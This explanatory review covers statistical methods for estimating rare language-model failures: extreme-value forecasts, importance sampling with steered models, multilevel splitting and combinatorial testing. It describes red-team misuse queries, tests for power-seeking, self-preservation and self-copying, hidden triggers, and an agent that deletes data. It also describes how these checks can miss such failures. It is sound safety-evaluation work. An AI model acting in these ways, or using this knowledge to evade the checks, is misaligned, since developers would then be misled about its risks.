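A clean run is weak evidence against rare failures, partly because each test records only a pass or a fail. Two prompts may both get refusals even though one would produce harm in one reply out of a thousand and the other in one out of a billion. Testers who estimate these elicitation probabilities can tell such prompts apart and see how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues extend that trend to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts than the one they tested.

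### Extending a line through the highest scores

The method starts with a sample of m queries from the same distribution as the n queries expected in deployment, where n is much larger than m. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest scores. In a sample of 10,000, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 10,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 1,000 reaches. They then fit a straight line,

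log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Setting that share to 1/n gives a forecast for the score that one query in n will exceed:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The last step is to convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the highest is 10⁻⁹, and the eight in between lie on the line. As queries become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a tenth, from 10 to 9, and if the line stays straight, it shrinks by another tenth with every further factor of ten. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻⁸·¹, and for the riskiest of a billion it is about 10⁻⁵·³, or 1 in 200,000. Testers can calculate the probability of one fixed reply even when it is too small to measure by counting replies, as 10⁻⁹ is, because a language model assigns a probability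 to every token it might produce next.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. If the largest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, the theory's central theorem limits that distribution to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores. They justify this by an analogy with training, in which a language model's error falls as a power of the amount of computation. Keeping the riskiest of n queries is a little like optimising for n steps, so they expect a similar power law. Support for choosing the Gumbel family over the other two comes only from this analogy and the data.

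The forecasts cover three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if each query gets one reply. Suppose 999 queries have an elicitation probability of 0.01% and one has 20%. The worst-query risk is then 20%, the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 10% is one in a thousand, and the aggregate risk is about 28%. Without the risky query, the aggregate risk would still be almost 10%.

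### Accuracy of the forecasts

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. Jones and colleagues divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

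The researchers also tested for misaligned actions by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which showed power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The model answered these questions under about 100,000 different system prompts, which are instructions that set a model's role.

The baseline for comparison is a normal distribution fitted to all the scores in each evaluation set. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

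| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

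The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because the model already chose the misaligned answer fairly often under some system prompts. A forecast is most useful before this happens. When no system prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error rose from 5 percentage points to 14, which is only slightly better than the normal distribution's 18.

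Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence or one key word in it, although the model could give the same information in many other words. To check a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted those that contained the key word. With deployment sets of up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. The forecasts anticipated 75% of the cases in which the worst-query risk passed 50% only in deployment.

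The forecasts can also help a red team choose between a cheap model that writes many queries and an expensive one that writes fewer, better ones. They were right about the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one specific reply. They had a language model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make the queries more effective. For one query, the most effective rewording raised the probability that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, would reply harmfully from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Testing a single wording is therefore a poor way to estimate the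 risk of a request.

Estimates from a random 30% of the reworded queries accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. However, nearly every original query had rewordings in both groups, so the experiment tested predictions about new wordings of familiar requests but not new kinds of request.

In their longest forecasts, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. They suggest that their method could extend to billions of queries. That would mean extending the line on a logarithmic plot by several more orders of magnitude, and their experiments don't test whether it stays straight that far.

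### The smooth-tail assumption

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which is hard to predict from measurements taken above it.

According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a forecast is accurate only if the line stays nearly straight up to the size of the deployment and the sample includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores there. This means the worst inputs that testers haven't seen must belong to the same smooth tail as the worst ones they have seen.

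Their analysis separates the forecast error into several parts. One part comes from the ten highest scores varying from sample to sample, and it remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores, this variation also makes forecasts too high on average. For a deployment 100 times the size of the sample, the average forecast would be about right for a deployment another 4.6 times larger. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

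The forecast is also wrong if scores curve away from the line as queries get rarer. It is too high if they rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster. It can be far too low when a rare, risky kind of input appears in deployment but is missing from the sample.

Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the sample.

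Jones and colleagues generated the queries on each topic from a single instruction, whereas the WildChat prompts came from many people with different purposes. A smooth tail is more plausible for the generated queries, which may partly explain why the forecasts did better on them, although the two studies also measured different behaviours. Research on repeated attacks gives another reason for caution. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that success rates follow no fixed power law as attempts increase, and that apparent changes in the law may come from the hardest prompts in a finite test set.

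The smooth-tail assumption in forecasting is analogous to incoherence in matrix completion. Both rule out exceptions that a sample would probably miss, and a sample that misses them can't confirm that they are absent. But the theorems that assume incoherence guarantee recovery from a sample of a stated size. The theorem about largest values describes only what happens as samples grow without limit, so it doesn't establish that any particular sample is large enough.

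### A separate cluster of failures

Suppose the model in the earlier example also has a trigger that appears in one query in ten million and always makes the model fail. The trigger doesn't affect the scores of queries that lack it. A sample of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. In the other 99.9% of samples, the ten highest scores and the forecast based on them are the same as they would be without the trigger.

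| Queries | Chance of including the cluster | Average number of failures from the cluster | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

In a billion queries, the trigger causes about 100 failures, but the forecast gives even the riskiest query only a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing one. The error in behaviour frequency is even larger. Extending the line until the elicitation probability reaches 50% forecasts about one such query in 10³⁶, when the true figure is one in ten million.

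If the sample does include the trigger, the method fails for a different reason, because an elicitation probability of 1 gives an infinite score and no straight line can pass through it. But the testers have already seen the failure, so they don't need a forecast to know that it can happen.

A failure would be easier to forecast if parts of its trigger, or similar phrases, raised the elicitation probability slightly and were common enough to appear in the sample. These partial matches could then have some of the highest scores and make the line rise faster. Forecasting therefore works best for failures that many inputs come close to causing, but the localised failures that concern a red team most may have no such near misses.

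### Training a model to have a more predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method can't solve this problem. A model's behaviour on common inputs may reveal almost nothing about its behaviour on rare ones, and in that case no method that relies only on common inputs can forecast the highest scores. They propose changing the model instead.

During training, they repeatedly divide a collection of inputs into a small sample and a much larger deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the sample, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk. When they removed this safeguard in one experiment and used a single fixed division, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability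 of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

That experiment used a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords left out of training, Schwarzer and Niekum's method reduced the squared forecast error of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was simply trained to reveal the password less often. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

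The method's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for better performance. Correcting the forecasts after training raised these factors to 52 and 26. On the toxic WildChat prompts, early training runs ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left ordinary replies almost unchanged, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

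A model may also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. In the password game, the measure covers only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

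These results apply to new passwords and prompts of the same kinds as those in training. The method can make the model's response to a rare kind of input more predictable only if training includes that kind of input or something similar enough for the effect to carry over. If a trigger occurs in one in ten million queries, a developer who doesn't know about it would need about 30 million random queries for a 95% chance of including it.

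### Which checks can expose a bad forecast

Testers can check a forecast within the range of their data. With 10,000 queries, they can fit the line to 1,000 and predict the highest scores among the other 9,000. A large error would suggest that the tail bends or that the ten highest scores are too noisy. Testers can also fit the line to the 20 or 50 highest scores instead of ten, and repeat the forecast on many random subsets to see how much it varies. Jones and colleagues didn't test how well their assumed distribution fitted each set of scores, but they recommend doing so and estimating the uncertainty.

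In the trigger example, all these checks would probably give reassuring results. If none of the 10,000 queries contains the trigger, no subset of them does either. The spread of forecasts from different subsets reflects the variation among ordinary queries, so it can be narrow even when every forecast is wrong about the cluster. A fresh sample of 10,000 queries would be a new test, but it would also have only a 0.1% chance of including the trigger.

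Comparing the sample with real traffic can show that testers missed a common kind of query, such as requests in another language. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a close overall match doesn't guarantee a good forecast. However similar two distributions are on two standard measures, their highest scores can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment. A cluster that makes up one in ten million queries barely changes either measure if those queries look much like the others.

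*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that their accuracy beyond the data is extremely difficult to evaluate in practice, and that researchers should therefore state their assumptions clearly. For a red team, that would mean reporting how many queries it ran, how it chose them, how far the forecast extends beyond them, and why it expects the worst unseen queries to resemble the worst ones in the sample.

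Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries arrive. The sample would then come from actual use and soon be far larger than any test set. A service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day gets ten million in about six minutes, so the trigger in the example would appear almost at once. Monitoring could reveal the cluster if it detected the failure, but by then the model would already have failed for a user.

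## Estimating very small failure probabilities with fewer samples

Forecasting extends a trend to untested inputs. Testers can also save tests with importance sampling, in which they deliberately draw inputs from a distribution where failures are common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. Statisticians have long used importance sampling for rare events in finance and manufacturing, and researchers have recently adapted it to language models.

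### Sampling where failures are common

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y, and let q(y) be the probability of the same reply under a different distribution, called the proposal. Testers draw N replies from the proposal and count each failing reply as

w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

failures instead of one. The sum of these weights, divided by N, estimates the model's own failure rate. If the proposal makes a harmful reply 100,000 times as likely, that reply counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing reply that the model can.

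Suppose a model fails once in a million replies, and a proposal raises the probability of every failing reply by the same factor, so that 10% of its replies fail. Among 1,000 replies from the proposal, about 100 fail, and each has a weight of 1/100,000. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million. The typical error is about 9.5% of the true value. Sampling directly from the model would need about 110 million replies for the same accuracy.

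The saving depends on how evenly the proposal raises the failing replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's replies that fail, the squared relative error is

(1/N) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first part shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. In the second, χ² measures how far the mix of failing replies under the proposal differs from the mix under the model. It is zero in the example above, but it can be very large if the proposal produces a few kinds of failure often and others too rarely.

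### Rare replies and rare inputs

Some methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate the small probability that a sampled reply is harmful. Others draw the input at random, always take the model's most likely output, and estimate the small probability that the input produces a failure.

Only methods that search over inputs help find failures concentrated in a few of them. The trigger in the forecasting example appears in one query in ten million, so testers could measure ordinary prompts' elicitation probabilities perfectly and still learn nothing about it. Methods for estimating the probability of rare replies are useful once testers have a prompt and want to know how risky it is.

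### Estimating how often one prompt fails

A single reply reveals little about that risk. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

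Those measurements took more than three million replies per model. To use fewer, Angell and colleagues choose a proposal that is an unsafe version of the same model, created by activation steering. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely.

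A strongly steered model may fail in ways that the original rarely would. The researchers therefore blend the two models' predictions at each token, and they can also return to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how to blend the predictions and when to switch back.

Estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues report that 500 steered replies can be enough to estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. A set of 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of including one such failure.

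The method constructs the steering from examples of the failure and needs harmful replies to choose the settings. Both are hard to get when the failure happens once in a billion replies. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, using a signal that is available even when none of the copy's replies fail. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the average log-probability that the copy gives the word at each position. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. They strengthen this penalty when the weights become too uneven and relax it once the weights are even enough.

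They tested this method, iterative unalignment, on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For ten tokens that each appeared in between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million texts, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each proposal took another 38,400 texts, but even including those, the method was roughly 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

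For common events, the training takes more work than it saves. When the event was three ordinary words in a fixed order, with a probability of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much work as plain sampling. The savings were also smaller for more complicated events. When three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every ordering, and the largest overall saving was about elevenfold.

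Real harmful behaviour is even more complicated and may have no obvious training signal. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Testers could train the proposal to issue delete commands, since the full failure requires one. Many attempts would lack the permissions and so wouldn't count as failures. This would waste samples but wouldn't bias the result. A signal that left out some ways of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might then almost never produce them.

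Testers can also use a less safety-trained version of a model without any weights. They blend the two models' predictions in different proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high enough to observe, and extend the trend to the original model. Suppose a prompt gets harmful replies 10% of the time when the original model makes up 60% of the blend, 1% at 70%, and 0.1% at 80%. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each 10-point increase, the original model alone fails once in 100,000 replies.

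With Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling. The comparison measured how well each method picked out prompts that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000, not how accurately it estimated their failure rates. The straight-line trend is also only an observed pattern. If the original model sometimes gives dangerous instructions in the form of a story, and the less safe version always gives them directly, adding more of the less safe version may not make the stories more common, in which case the trend would describe only the direct answers.

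### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common steps. Testers need a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. They draw some samples, set a threshold that a tenth of them pass, discard the rest, and make copies of those that passed. They then vary the copies at random, keeping only changes that stay above the threshold, and set a higher threshold for the new set. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the successive levels and F is the failure, then

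P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | last level).

If the chance of passing each of six levels is 10%, the probability of failure is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the typical error would be about 23%. Plain sampling with the same total of 6,000 samples would produce no failures 99.4% of the time. In practice, splitting is less efficient than this because the copies start out identical and take many steps to become independent.

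*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of failure for a fixed prompt by pausing the model at several points, grouping the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, and giving each group about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

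For example, suppose 98 of 100 unfinished replies look ordinary and two look promising. Each group gets 50 continuations. Each continuation of an ordinary reply has a weight of 0.98/50, and each continuation of a promising one has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five continuations of promising replies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

All the text comes from the original model, so nobody has to design a proposal. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however they form the groups. They can also reuse the same replies if they change the definition of failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may not cover the new one. But the savings depend on early signs of failure, which they look for in the model's activations. If dangerous replies show no sign until their last sentence, the groups don't separate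 them from ordinary ones, and the method has no advantage over plain sampling.

### Searching for rare inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the case where the input is rare. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and sequences of random English words, and estimated the probability that a model's most likely next token was a chosen target. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times per target.

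Their first method estimates how strongly each possible token, at each position in the input, pushes the model towards the target. It then draws the tokens with the strongest push more often and weights the results as before. This can miss targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two input tokens match. Their second method can find such combinations because it changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high score for the target. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

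Both methods return zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no such input. They run the model on ordinary random inputs and record the activations just before the output. They split each set of activations into two parts and combine the first part from one input with the second part from another. About 65,000 inputs give more than four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

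The Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. No feasible search could find an input with a particular hash, but treating the hash as random gives each possible hash a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption of randomness, which a deliberately hidden trigger could violate.

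Wu and Hilton found both forms of importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation. But many of the estimates were zero, which their error measure can't handle, so before comparing the methods they adjusted each one's results with a formula fitted to the correct answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that testers wouldn't have those answers in practice. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

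Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It scores each activation by the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative unless the target scores highest. At each level, it discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the others, and moves the copies around while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The method had a smaller squared error on the log probability than activation extrapolation for all three models. Activation extrapolation did better under measures that penalise underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

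Working with activations avoids having to search for a text that causes a failure, but the sampler may reach activations that no real text produces. The estimate also depends on the fitted distribution where there is little or no data. Parulekar and Liu got some estimates that were far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs, and traced these errors to a fitted distribution that didn't match the real one at its extremes.

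Splitting also needs a score for how close an input is to failure, and there is no obvious one for jailbreaks. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. It converts them into lists of numbers, then scores a new case by its position relative to the two groups. On images of handwritten digits with small random changes, its estimates of a classifier's error rate were off by about 0.001 percentage points on average, compared with 0.57 points for splitting with a hand-designed score. But the error rate averaged 0.4%, which is high enough that plain sampling could estimate it to within about 10% of its true value from 25,000 images.

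For jailbreaks, they used a language model to attack Llama 3.1 8B over up to 20 turns, and scored the replies from the activations of the model that judged them. A high score is only a stand-in for a real jailbreak, so they correct for the difference with

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score highly. If 1% of cases score highly, precision is 50%, and recall is 75%, the jailbreak rate is 1% × 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67%.

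The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks worked 5–25% of the time. The failure was rare because Wang and colleagues assumed that as few as one user in 1,000 was an attacker, and multiplied the attack success rate by that share. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find a tiny group of prompts that work when nearly all others fail.

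The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks made by a different method, the error was about 42%. Recalculating precision and recall from labelled examples of the new jailbreaks reduced the error to 2.9%. Testers can't do this for a kind of jailbreak they haven't seen. If such jailbreaks get low scores, the real recall is lower than measured, and the estimated rate is too low.

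### When the search misses part of the failure region

All these methods need to reach every part of the failure region that contributes much to its probability. In importance sampling, the proposal has to produce each important kind of failure often enough for it to appear in the sample. In splitting, some samples have to pass through the levels to reach each of these kinds. In a blend of two models, the less safe version has to fail in the same ways as the original.

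Finding only some failures is more dangerous than finding none, because an estimate of zero makes testers suspicious, while a partial estimate looks normal. Suppose a model produces two kinds of harmful reply, direct instructions and instructions disguised as a story, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, so its total failure rate is one in a million. Suppose also that 10% of replies sampled from a proposal are harmful, but 999 of every 1,000 harmful replies are direct instructions.

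A sample of 1,000 replies from this proposal has a 90% chance of containing no story. The estimate is then about 1 in 2 million, half the true rate. The 100 or so failures all have the same weight, so the calculated error is still about 9.5%. If one story appears, which happens about 9% of the time, its weight is 1,000 times that of a direct instruction and the estimate rises to about 5.5 in a million. These occasional large overestimates make the method right on average. Its true relative error is about 158% by Yang and colleagues' formula.

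The underestimate can be much larger. If stories accounted for 99% of the model's failures and the proposal almost never produced them, a typical estimate would be 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million. The calculated error would still be 9.5%, and repeated runs would nearly always give similar estimates.

Testers often check importance sampling by calculating how evenly the weight is spread over the failing samples. One common measure is the effective sample size ratio. In the example with equal numbers of stories and direct instructions, a sample without stories would have a perfect ratio of 100%, although the correct value for this proposal is 0.4%. Yang and colleagues use this ratio to guide training but warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

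Rare inputs raise the same problem. Suppose a model has that one-in-ten-million trigger, and ordinary jailbreaks make up another one in a billion queries. A search that starts from known jailbreaks could estimate their probability accurately but still report a total failure rate of one in a billion, about 100 times too low. Splitting would do no better if queries similar to the trigger looked harmless, because the first set of queries would almost certainly not include the trigger and later levels would move towards the ordinary jailbreaks.

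High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. If an estimate can't be negative and is right on average, it can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 1 in 20 million, but it sets no upper limit. Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their method, under an assumption about the estimate at each level. Their guarantee holds even if testers stop early, but it also limits only overestimates.

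To get an upper limit, testers can draw half of the sample from the original model and half from the proposal, and calculate the weights for the combined distribution, so that no weight exceeds 2. If 1,000 such samples contain no failures of some kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the probability of that kind, the same as 500 ordinary samples would give. Importance sampling doesn't improve on plain sampling for failures that the proposal doesn't produce.

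Blending the models at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, is a weaker safeguard. It keeps every reply possible, but if the original model contributes 10% of the blend, each token the steered model would never choose becomes ten times less likely. A reply with ten such tokens could become ten billion times less likely.

### What plain sampling can check

Researchers usually validate these methods by comparing them with plain sampling on failures common enough for plain sampling to measure. The number of samples that plain sampling needs rises quickly as failures become rarer. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion samples.

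| Method | Source of the reference values | Rarest failures checked |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 ordinary replies per request | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Observed attack results, multiplied by the assumed share of attackers | About 5 in 100,000 in the main results |
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | 4.3 billion random inputs | About 1 in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's next-token probabilities, for single tokens | About 1 in a billion |

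Even 4.3 billion inputs are barely enough to estimate the smallest of these probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times among them, and Parulekar and Liu put the uncertainty in such a reference value at about 48%. Yang and colleagues get more precise values for single tokens by adding up the probability that the token appears next at each point in many ordinary texts. This works even if the token never appears, but there is no similar method for an event like deleting important data.

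Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are far below the range they could check. For one request, they estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply 5 times in a trillion. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 replies would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, but it would also contain none 90% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling could therefore miss an error of more than a millionfold in the estimate.

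The tests also leave out failures that plain sampling didn't find. Angell and colleagues compare the two methods only on requests with at least one harmful reply among the 10,000. Wu and Hilton chose only targets that appeared at least once in the 4.3 billion inputs. These choices are reasonable, since a comparison needs a known answer, but good results on these tests don't show how a method performs on a failure nobody has observed.

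Plain sampling is worth running alongside these methods because it can find failures they systematically miss. If importance sampling gives a failure rate of one in a billion and a million ordinary samples contain even one confirmed failure, the estimate is almost certainly too low. But a million samples have a 95% chance of including a failure only if the true rate is at least 3 in a million. For rarer failures, testers can compare estimates from proposals built in different ways. A large disagreement suggests that at least one proposal has missed some failures, but two proposals built from the same known jailbreaks may agree because they miss the same ones.

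## Spreading and steering the tests

Importance sampling and splitting need either examples of a failure or a score that guides the search towards one. Testers who have neither can still use fewer tests if they have some idea which kinds of prompt a failure might affect. They can spread their tests evenly over those kinds, or use early results to choose later tests.

### Testing each category separately

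Suppose a model fails on 20% of the prompts in one category, such as requests for legal advice in Welsh, and this category makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts in ordinary traffic. A random prompt then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing the failure, so testers need about 1.5 million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they instead divide traffic into 1,000 categories and send 14 prompts from each, they send 14,000 in total, and the 14 requests for legal advice in Welsh have a 96% chance of including a failure.

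Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It needs fewer tests here because it gives a rare category as many tests as a common one. Each of the 1,000 categories gets a thousandth of the tests, which is 100 times the rare category's share of traffic. Stratifying would not reduce the number of tests needed if that category made up a thousandth of traffic, and random prompts would find the failure more easily if it made up a tenth.

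Testers can still estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of traffic and summing the results. If 3 of the 14 Welsh prompts fail and nothing else does, the estimate is about 2 failures per million prompts. But 14 prompts are enough only for failures that are common within their category. A category with no failures in 14 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. Finding a category that fails 1% of the time takes 299 prompts per category, or 299,000 in total, compared with about 30 million if prompts are drawn at random from traffic.

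How many tests this saves also depends on the list of categories. If nobody lists legal advice in Welsh, those prompts end up under "everything else", which gets 14 prompts like any other category. Testers also need a way to produce realistic prompts for each category, because a model that fails on 20% of real requests may fail more or less often on artificial ones.

### Covering combinations of features

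Categories can overlap, so one prompt can test many of them. Suppose testers describe every prompt by 20 yes/no features, such as whether it is in English, asks for a list or contains a spelling mistake. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of these features, and each choice has eight possible settings, which makes 9,120 categories. Testing them one by one would take 9,120 prompts, but every prompt belongs to 1,140 of them. If testers set each feature of each prompt by tossing a coin, 91 prompts have a 95% chance of covering all 9,120 categories.

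This approach is called combinatorial testing. The number of tests rises steeply with the number of features that a failure depends on:

| Features that must have exact values | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting one given setting | Random tests for a 95% chance of covering every setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 91 |
| 6 | 191 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | about 3,100 | about 22,600 |
| 20 | about 3.1 million | about 17.7 million |

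In the last row, a failure occurs in only one of 1,048,576 possible settings. Testers could avoid repeats by working through the settings in order, but they might still have to try all of them.

These figures apply only if a failure occurs every time its features are present. If three features together cause a failure in only one in five replies, testers need about 480 random tests instead of 91 for a 95% chance of seeing every failure of this kind.

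The method comes from conventional software testing. In LogiGear Magazine's *D. Richard Kuhn*, the NIST computer scientist recalls learning of work at Bell Labs that applied the design of experiments to testing. The idea was that some failures happen only when several conditions interact. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is set to 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings would reveal this fault.

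They then asked how many conditions it takes to trigger real faults. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough information to tell, 97% involved faults that testers could have found by trying all pairs of settings, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The pattern was similar in 329 error reports from a NASA data system.

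If no fault depends on more than a certain number of conditions, testing every combination of that many conditions is as good as testing every possible input. Kuhn and colleagues consider a system with 20 inputs that each take ten values, giving 10²⁰ combinations. They estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Such a set of tests, called a covering array, is smaller than a random set with the same coverage because its designers avoid repeating combinations unnecessarily.

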